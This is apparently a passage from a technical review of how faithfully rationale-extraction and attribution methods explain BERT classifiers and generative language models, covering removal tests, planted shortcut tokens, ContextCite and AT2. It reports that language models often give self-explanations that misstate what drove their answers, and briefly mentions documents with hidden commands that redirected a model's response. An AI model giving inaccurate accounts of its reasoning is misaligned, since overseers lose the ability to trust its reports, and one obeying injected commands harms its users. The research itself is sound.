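| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Rationale removed | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Rationale alone | 0.85 | 0.89 |
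| Empty text | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Before normalisation, the rationale looks four times as comprehensive for classifier A as for classifier B, and five times worse on sufficiency. After normalisation, its scores for the two classifiers hardly differ. In real data, normalisation removed most of the gap in comprehensiveness between FEVER's "supports" and "refutes" classes, but not the gaps between classes in Movie Reviews and MultiRC.

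Normalisation also has limits. An empty text is as unlike most classifiers' training data as a broken sentence is, so *p*(∅) may also depend on the random starting weights. And if *p*(∅) is close to the model's output for the full text, the divisor is tiny and the score becomes unstable.

It doesn't help with redundant evidence either. Another Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotators marked only one. The model stayed confident when given only the marked attack, but removing that attack lowered the probability by just 0.001 because the other was still there. Low comprehensiveness is a fair criticism of that rationale if it is meant to contain all the evidence, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the marked words.

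Carton and colleagues also found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores kept fluctuating as training continued, especially sufficiency on FEVER. They warn that these fluctuations could decide a close comparison between methods or models.

### Ways of removing a word

Deletion is only one way to take a word away from BERT. The table shows six, using "superb" as the example.

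| Method | What happens to "superb" |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The token disappears and later tokens move up one place |
| [MASK] | The mask token takes its place |
| Attention blocking | The token stays, but no position can draw on it |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the token's learned vector |
| Marginalising | A language model proposes likely words, and the test averages over them |
| Partial masking | Some of the 768 numbers become zero, depending on the token's score |

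Hase and colleagues compared the first five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, with ten training runs of each model on SNLI and on film-review sentences. They removed the same random tokens with each method, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the method. Blocking attention and using [MASK] lowered accuracy the least. On the film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than [MASK] did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did.

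Marginalising was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because its texts should look the most natural. One possible reason is that a likely substitute for "superb" is often another opinion, such as "terrible", which adds evidence for the wrong label. Accuracy would then depend on more than how strange the text is. Hase and colleagues tested some methods again after training on incomplete texts, though not marginalising, and the differences between them almost disappeared.

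Zhao and Aletras (2023) introduced partial masking in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. They object that the usual tests treat every word in a rationale alike, even if one scores much higher than another. Their sufficiency test keeps each number in a token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score and sets the rest to zero. If "superb" scores 0.60 and "acting" 0.25, the test keeps on average about 461 of the 768 numbers for "superb" and 192 for "acting". Their comprehensiveness test instead sets that many to zero on average. Both tests use the scores of all the tokens, so nobody has to choose a rationale length.

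Zhao and Aletras judged the tests themselves by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a real method's scores do better on a test than random ones. They used BERT, SciBERT and RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets. DeepLift, one of the methods in the table, scores tokens by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input.

| Test | Attention | Attention × gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients | DeepLift | Average |
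|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, whole tokens | 0.404 | 0.405 | 0.358 | 0.428 | 0.372 | 0.394 |
| Comprehensiveness, partial masking | 0.525 | 0.514 | 0.526 | 0.516 | 0.561 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency, whole tokens | 0.400 | 0.383 | 0.300 | 0.368 | 0.294 | 0.349 |
| Sufficiency, partial masking | 0.479 | 0.480 | 0.444 | 0.467 | 0.441 | 0.462 |

The ranking of attribution methods can depend on how words are removed. By comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients ranks first when whole tokens are removed and fourth when they are partially masked, while DeepLift moves from fourth to first. By sufficiency, the order is almost the same either way.

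Despite the improvement, the best test here is right only 53 per cent of the time on average, while a coin toss between two sets of scores would be right half the time. The comparison is rough because ties count against the test. Diagnosticity also assumes that the real methods are more faithful than random scores, so a low value could mean that some of them are not. Still, a deletion score for a single text seems to be very weak evidence. Averages over many texts can be more reliable, but only if the errors are not all in the same direction.

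Partial masking also introduces a new bias. Suppose a second method gives "superb" 0.36 and "acting" 0.0625, the squares of the first method's scores. Both methods rank the words identically, but the comprehensiveness test removes about 43 per cent of these two vectors for the first method and 21 per cent for the second. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that differences between methods may reflect how much text they mark as important. Its correction raises each method's scores to a power that brings the expected amount of marked text to a common target. Here, a power of one half turns the second method's scores into the first's.

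One of Zhao and Aletras's examples, a news report from Athens, may show this bias. When whole tokens were removed, comprehensiveness was 0.186 for Integrated Gradients and 0.194 for random scores. With partial masking, comprehensiveness was 0.997 for Integrated Gradients and 0.003 for random scores, and sufficiency (here, higher is better) was 0.962 and 0.315. Integrated Gradients may have ranked the words well, but we would expect the same pattern if its scores were just larger, because large scores remove more of the input in the comprehensiveness test and keep more of it in the sufficiency test.

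### Planted words

None of these tests has a known correct answer to check against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) created one by planting artificial words in the training data, then checked which methods found them. The planted words act as a shortcut, a simple rule that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

1. They invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that occur nowhere in the original texts.
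2. They inserted them into copies of some training texts and set the label by the token. A copy of the film review with "#0" in it would be labelled negative, despite the praise.
3. They trained one BERT classifier on the original texts plus these copies, which made the dataset 20 per cent larger, and another on the original texts alone.
4. They tested both on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The first classifier was at least 99.7 per cent accurate and the second was at chance, so the first must have used the planted tokens.
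5. They scored the tokens with each method and counted how many of the top-ranked ones were planted.

The tests also included two shortcuts harder than the single token. In one, "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if a third special token is also present. In the other, both "#0" and "#1" are present, and the label depends on which comes first. The table gives the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single token and the top two for the harder shortcuts.

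| Method, on BERT | SST-2: single / in context / ordered | IMDB: single / in context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, [PAD] baseline | 0.79 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.28 / 0.47 / 0.27 |
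| LIME, unknown-word token | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 |
| LIME, [MASK] | 0.98 / 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.93 / 0.76 / 0.67 |

The length of the gradient, one of the simplest scores, found almost every planted token on BERT, but in the deletion tests by Brinner and Zarrieß, its comprehensiveness was far below LIME's. The classifiers and settings differ, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat either kind of test as final. The planted-token results also vary by architecture. On LSTMs, gradient length usually found only one of the two tokens in the harder shortcuts, while gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found every shortcut that consisted of one token.

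The details of each method again made a large difference. LIME worked better in most settings when it replaced words with the unknown-word token instead of [MASK]. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning includes the unknown-word token but not [MASK]. Deleting words worked worse on average than either replacement.

A planted word is much easier to find than natural evidence because it decides the label alone or with one other word, and nothing else in the text matters. In an ordinary review, many words each contribute a little, and some count against the label. A method could find the planted word "#0" every time and still rank "acting", "but" and "superb" badly in an ordinary review.

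The test is most relevant to someone looking for a similar shortcut. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of the text in IMDB reviews that contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10". Their ordered and in-context shortcuts imitate such ratings, because a reader can tell little about the film from "3" alone.

### Repeated training runs

If random starting weights influence the scores, retraining the same BERT classifier could change the rationale for a text. The evidence on how often this happens is mostly indirect. Hase and colleagues trained ten classifiers per dataset and resampled both texts and training runs to get confidence intervals. On Evidence Inference, the interval for LIME's comprehensiveness ran from about 0.42 to 0.53. This shows how uncertain the average score is, not how many words rationales from two runs share. Bastings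 and colleagues used a single run for each result, so small differences in their table may be due to chance.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which equally accurate models produced contradictory explanations of the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention weights varied considerably between runs on some hospital notes, but their models were LSTMs.

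Two different rationales could both be faithful if the two trained models rely on different words. Lyu and colleagues make a similar point with sorting algorithms, which all return the same list but reach it in different ways. So variation between training runs doesn't prove that a method is unfaithful. But a rationale from one run explains the model trained in that run, and is poor evidence about BERT classifiers in general or about the dataset.

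### Should the model be trained for the test?

Madsen and colleagues address the concern about unfamiliar text in their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effect of changing the input, within a set tolerance. Validity requires the model to have been trained on inputs changed in the same way. An ordinary BERT classifier fails the validity condition when a test deletes tokens or replaces them with zero vectors. [MASK] is a borderline case because BERT's pre-training includes it but fine-tuning does not.

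Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, whose language model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in masked tokens and so meets the masking condition by design. They therefore have an interest in a definition that excludes most explanations of existing models. But their argument doesn't depend on Steerling-8B. Hase and colleagues reached much the same conclusion five years earlier, and LIME's better results with the unknown-word token are also consistent with it.

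The condition is probably too strict to apply to every test. It would rule out deletion tests on classifiers that can't be retrained, even when a method beats random scores by a wide margin. It is also vague about how similar the training texts must be to the test texts. Training on randomly masked reviews doesn't necessarily prepare a model for reviews that have lost only their most important words.

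Redundant evidence is still a problem when validity holds. In the earlier toy classifier, removing "acting" or "superb" alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 1. If the predicted effect of removing several words is the sum of their scores, scores of 0.5 each are right for the pair but wrong by 0.5 for each word alone. Scores of 1/3 each make the largest error as small as possible, but they are still wrong by 1/3 in all three cases. This classifier therefore cannot satisfy agreement with a tolerance below 1/3, however it was trained.

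### Words that matter together

A list of single words can't show how words combine to support a prediction. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (July 2026), illustrates this with a fact-checking example from FEVER. The highest-scoring tokens might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they don't show that "Rodney" in the claim supports the prediction because it matches "Rodney" in the evidence. Sun describes two alternatives, which score pairs of tokens or pairs of longer spans. The example doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

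The ordered shortcut of Bastings and colleagues is a clearer case because the right answer is known. The predicted label depends only on the order of "#0" and "#1", so a perfect rationale contains both tokens whichever label the model predicts. Gradient length found both almost every time, but a reader given them as a list could not tell which label they supported. Highlighting them in the text would at least show their order.

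Carton and colleagues found signs of combined evidence in real data by removing random words from human rationales. If words are only useful together, removing one should quickly make the rationale insufficient, but comprehensiveness should fall slowly because the removed word adds little to the rest of the text. They saw this pattern for RoBERTa on e-SNLI and MultiRC, which both require comparing two texts. In film reviews and Wikipedia comments, they found mostly redundancy. Single-word rationales may therefore lose more in fact-checking and question answering than in sentiment classification.

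Scoring pairs of words produces far too many scores for anyone to read when the text is long. The nine-word review has 36 pairs, but a 500-word review has 124,750.

### What to look for in a paper

A paper that claims a method is faithful should at least compare it with random rationales. Random search is a harder and more informative baseline than a single random ordering. When Hase and colleagues gave each method about the same amount of computation, LIME had worse sufficiency than random search in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A method that does worse than random search may still be useful, but its sufficiency is no reason to prefer it. Another easy check, which Lyu and colleagues consider reasonable, is to randomise the classifier's weights and see whether the rationale changes. If the rationale stays the same, it cannot depend much on what the model learned.

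The paper should also remove words in more than one way and report whether the ranking of methods stays the same. For BERT, blocking attention to the words and replacing them with [MASK] are both sensible choices, and deleting them is useful for comparison with older results. Sarpong and Commey, who propose a ten-item reporting checklist, argue that every scoring method relies on assumptions and that papers should state theirs, such as the reference input and how they alter the text.

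Finally, papers should report the spread as well as the average of results from several training runs. It would also help to report how many words the rationales for the same text share across runs, because the selected words can change even when average scores stay the same.

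## Can rationales be extracted from generative language models in the same way?

Generative models such as Llama and GPT are decoders, which write text one token at a time. If a decoder only has to label the film review with one word, its task is close to BERT's, and most scoring methods need only small changes. Extraction gets harder when the answer is a paragraph about a long document, or when the model is available only through a commercial interface.

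In a decoder, each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The vector at "plot" can therefore contain information from "the" but not from "superb", which comes later. A decoder also has no [CLS] token. It predicts each new token from the final vector at the position just before it, so for a one-word label the last position of the prompt plays the role of [CLS]. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token receives much of the attention, so it has to be excluded when scoring tokens by attention.

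A longer answer consists of many predictions. The probability of a response *r*<sub>1</sub> … *r<sub>m</sub>* to a prompt *X* is

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_m\mid X)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}p(r_j\mid X,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

A rationale can explain a whole response, one sentence of it, or a single token, and these rationales may differ. Each generated token also becomes input for later ones, so the rationale for a token may include text the model generated earlier.

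Inputs are also much longer, so methods such as leave-one-out take a lot of computation. In one collection of Wikipedia articles used below, the average article has 166 sentences and the longest has 872. Commercial models usually expose neither attention weights nor gradients, which rules out many other methods.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, extended the idea behind LIME to generated text. Their method finds the sentences of a document that led a model to a particular response:

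1. The model answers a question about the document, and ContextCite splits the document into *d* sentences.
2. ContextCite draws a random list *v* of *d* ones and zeros, which keeps each sentence with a probability of one half, and deletes the others.
3. The model processes the shortened document together with its original response. This gives *f*(*v*), the probability that it would now write the same response.
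4. ContextCite repeats steps 2 and 3, for example 32 times, and fits a linear model to the results.

With *n* shortened documents, the fit minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\log\frac{f(v_i)}{1-f(v_i)}-b-\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_jv_{ij}\right)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|$$

The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the score of sentence *j*. The logarithm converts probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, to an unbounded scale. If removing one sentence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the converted value falls from 1.39 to −1.39, so the sentence should score about 2.8. The last term, known as LASSO, sets most weights to exactly zero.

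A response usually depends on only a few sentences, so 32 runs can be enough for a document of 98 sentences. In theory, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to *k* log *d*, where *k* is the number of sentences the response depends on and *d* is the number in the document. If *k* stayed the same, going from 100 sentences to 800 would require only about 45 per cent more runs.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured the fall in the log-probability of the response, which is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. They also removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sentences ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. On summaries and question answering with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs did at least as well as gradients, leave-one-out and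 averaged attention. Averaged attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. The paper gives these results only as charts. Both measures favour ContextCite because they delete sentences in the same way as it does.

A more independent check used documents with hidden commands that changed the model's response, much as Bastings and colleagues planted words for BERT. ContextCite gave the command the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In two sets of about 20 attacks on Phi-3-mini, it did so in 90 and 85 per cent of cases. Like the planted words, such commands are easier to find than ordinary evidence.

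ContextCite takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, though the runs can be done in parallel and reused to explain each sentence of the response separately. Its linear scores can misrepresent redundant evidence, such as a fact that several sentences repeat. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by making "he" refer to someone else. And if the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may follow from the first, in which case no sentence of the document gets a high score for it.

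A low score for a sentence that supports the response can be correct, because the model may have learned the fact during training and not used the document. A faithful rationale for such a response can be empty, even if a reader could easily find supporting text.

### Learning which attention heads to use

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to avoid repeating these removals for every response. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per attention head and scores a piece of text *i* by

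$$s_i=\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\theta_{lh}\,a_{lh}(i)$$

where *a<sub>lh</sub>*(*i*) is the attention that the generated tokens give to that piece in head *h* of layer *l*, averaged over the generated tokens. A version for BERT-base would have 144 coefficients.

Suppose one head gives the relevant sentence 0.5 of its attention and an irrelevant one 0.1, while another head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the two heads gives scores of 0.3 and 0.4, so the irrelevant sentence ranks higher. Weighting the heads by coefficients of 1 and 0.1 instead gives 0.51 and 0.17, which puts the relevant sentence first.

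To learn the coefficients, AT2 hides 32 random sets of tokens in each of 2,000 training examples by blocking attention to them in every layer. It then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores correlate with the measured effects of hiding the tokens. AT2 is therefore trained for faithfulness, unlike ExpNet, which learned to predict what people would mark.

Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 responses at 32 passes each. Once trained, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. It therefore takes less computation overall beyond about 2,000 responses.

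On Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AT2 performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many removals for each response, and clearly better than gradients and averaged attention. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. The DeepSeek model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and AT2 also traced the answer to sentences in that reasoning. The model wrote those sentences itself, so someone would still have to trace them back to the input to get a rationale in the sense used here.

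AT2 therefore shows that attention weights contain useful information about what a decoder relied on, once removals have shown which heads to trust. It doesn't show that plain attention is a good explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a weighted sum ignores interactions between tokens, and that attention serves all the words the model might write next. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, although it writes only one.

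Work on scoring generated text continued in 2026. Sun's thesis cites papers by Pan and colleagues and by Pramanik and colleagues that adapt highlighting methods to decoders and to outputs of several tokens. It also includes a framework, published in 2026, for testing whether highlights show how a model uses a supplied text.

### Asking the model for its highlights

A generative model can also be prompted to label the review and then quote the words behind the label. This works through any interface, but the quoted words need not be the ones the model used to produce the label. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes the same problem in models that cite documents. A model can reach an answer first and then find a document that supports it, in which case the citation is correct but not faithful.

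*Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared prompted highlights with highlights from attention and gradients. The table shows token F1 against human rationales for Llama-3-8B, before and after fine-tuning on each task. Each method selected the same number of words as the annotators.

| Highlights | e-SNLI | FEVER | Medical biographies |
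|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 |
| Prompted | 43.1 → 30.0 | 28.8 → 32.6 | 60.0 → 59.8 |
| Attention | 28.7 → 28.6 | 33.9 → 34.8 | 26.5 → 29.6 |
| Gradient × input | 44.6 → 49.2 | 35.3 → 36.3 | 45.6 → 46.7 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the model's accuracy on e-SNLI, which had been close to chance. Its gradient scores then agreed more closely with the human rationales, but the agreement of its prompted highlights fell almost to the random level. Fine-tuning may simply have damaged the model's ability to follow the highlighting instruction. Even so, the result shows that a model can improve at a task while getting worse at quoting the evidence for it.

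Fayyaz and colleagues then masked the highlighted words and checked whether the prediction changed. They conclude that prompted highlights are less faithful than attention- and gradient-based ones. They also suggest that the models' low accuracy explains some of the unclear results in earlier studies. A model that answers "entailment" to everything will keep that answer whichever words are masked, so no method can look faithful on this test.

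Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their 2026 revision, they tested four open models, including Gemma3 and Qwen3, on film reviews, news about forced labour and claims about the climate. They report that the highlights models give when prompted are faithful, whereas scores from relevance propagation (the family that includes AttnLRP) tend to pick out structural and formatting tokens. For reviews and news, they asked for highlights only when the model had classified the text correctly, while Fayyaz and colleagues also included misclassified texts. The models and scoring methods differed too, so we can't tell from these two studies which kind of highlight is more faithful.

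A decoder may well rely on a line break or the word "Answer:" as a signal to output a label, so including these formatting tokens in the rationale may not be a mistake. But they don't explain why the label is "positive", and in a rationale of fixed length they leave less room for words from the review. It seems sensible to drop the fixed parts of the prompt before ranking, as one would drop [CLS] and [SEP].

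Removal tests can also use text alone, by asking the model to classify the review again without the words it named. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used checks of this kind and found that the faithfulness of the explanations depended heavily on the model and dataset. It concluded that such explanations can't generally be trusted. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to the tests because a generative model may answer differently on a second run, and removing a comma can change its answer. Repeating each query and comparing the results with those from removing random words would address much of this objection, but would take more computation.

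Researchers have also tried training models to name the words that influenced their decisions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scoring method to find the most influential word and trains the model to name it, so the model can learn only what the scoring method detects. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts something into the input and rewards the model for mentioning it if and only if the insertion changed the decision. Without this condition, the model could earn the reward by repeating the entire input.

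The most recent proposal, *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, September 2026), needs no training. It distinguishes explanations that omit something that influenced the answer from those that cite something that didn't. The method removes the concepts that the model's explanation did not cite as influential, then asks the model again. This resembles a select-then-predict model built from prompts, since the second answer cannot depend on the removed text. The paper reports more faithful explanations on two datasets, by two measures. However, the second answer can differ from the first, and then its explanation doesn't account for the original answer.

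### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

Two studies from 2026 tested explanations by whether they help an observer predict how the model will answer a related question. Both studied written explanations, so they are only indirectly relevant to extracted text.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used 1,204 pairs of questions about the same Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other, with and without an explanation. Some explanations were sentences made from removal-based scores, such as "The most important tokens for the model's prediction are …". The model being explained wrote others. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

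| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Scored evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before its answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A quoted sentence helped far more than the model's after-the-fact explanation, and rewording the evidence removed most of the benefit. This favours extracted text, provided the unit is a sentence. Single tokens did poorly, but their scores may still have been right, because a token can be influential and still tell an observer little about another question.

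The large gains from step-by-step reasoning should be interpreted cautiously. When Hong and Roth gave the observer Llama's reasoning to predict other models, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, so about three quarters of the original gain was not specific to Llama. In one of their examples, the reasoning also appears to discuss the follow-up question itself, which would make the prediction easy.

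Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most were short descriptions of patients, employees or customers that differed in at most two details. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

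where *A* is the observer's accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The models' explanations achieved between 0.11 and 0.37. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones, which suggests that they contained some information specific to the model. But 5 to 15 per cent of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction. GPT-5.2, for example, explained a choice in a traffic dilemma by a principle of not intervening, then intervened when the genders of the pedestrians were swapped.

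These results don't carry over to highlights. A written explanation can state a rule, such as "patients under 50 rarely have heart disease", that an observer can apply to other cases. Highlighting "between 40 and 50 years old" doesn't state the rule or show whether being that age makes heart disease more or less likely. Also, a helpful explanation doesn't have to name every word that influenced the answer.

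### Which BERT methods still work

| Method | Decoder with open weights | Interface that returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, rollout | from the position before each generated token | no |
| Gradients, relevance propagation | for a chosen token or passage of the response | no |
| Deletion, LIME, Shapley sampling | with the probability of the response | only by repeating queries |
| Select-then-predict | yes | by sending only the selected text |
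| Prompted highlights | yes | yes |

Gradients and relevance propagation carry over most directly, once someone has chosen which part of the response to explain. Rollout can also run on a decoder, but in the ContextCite experiments it was less effective than averaging the attention weights. Training attention on human rationales seems to carry over less well, since it helped Pythia less reliably than BERT.

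Decoders generally lack a [MASK] token, so deletion methods need a substitute. ContextCite deletes the text, and AT2 blocks attention to it. Some interfaces return probabilities only for generated tokens, which is enough to test a one-word label but not to rescore a fixed paragraph. If the interface returns only text, the user has to estimate probabilities by repeating the query. With 100 repetitions, an estimate near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. Testing 32 shortened documents this way would take 3,200 queries for a single label. A long response will rarely recur word for word, so the user would also need a way to decide whether two responses mean the same thing.

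Select-then-predict works through any interface if the user sends only the selected sentences in a new conversation. The answer can still depend on what the model learned in training. This matters more for a model that can answer many questions without any document than for a BERT classifier of film reviews.
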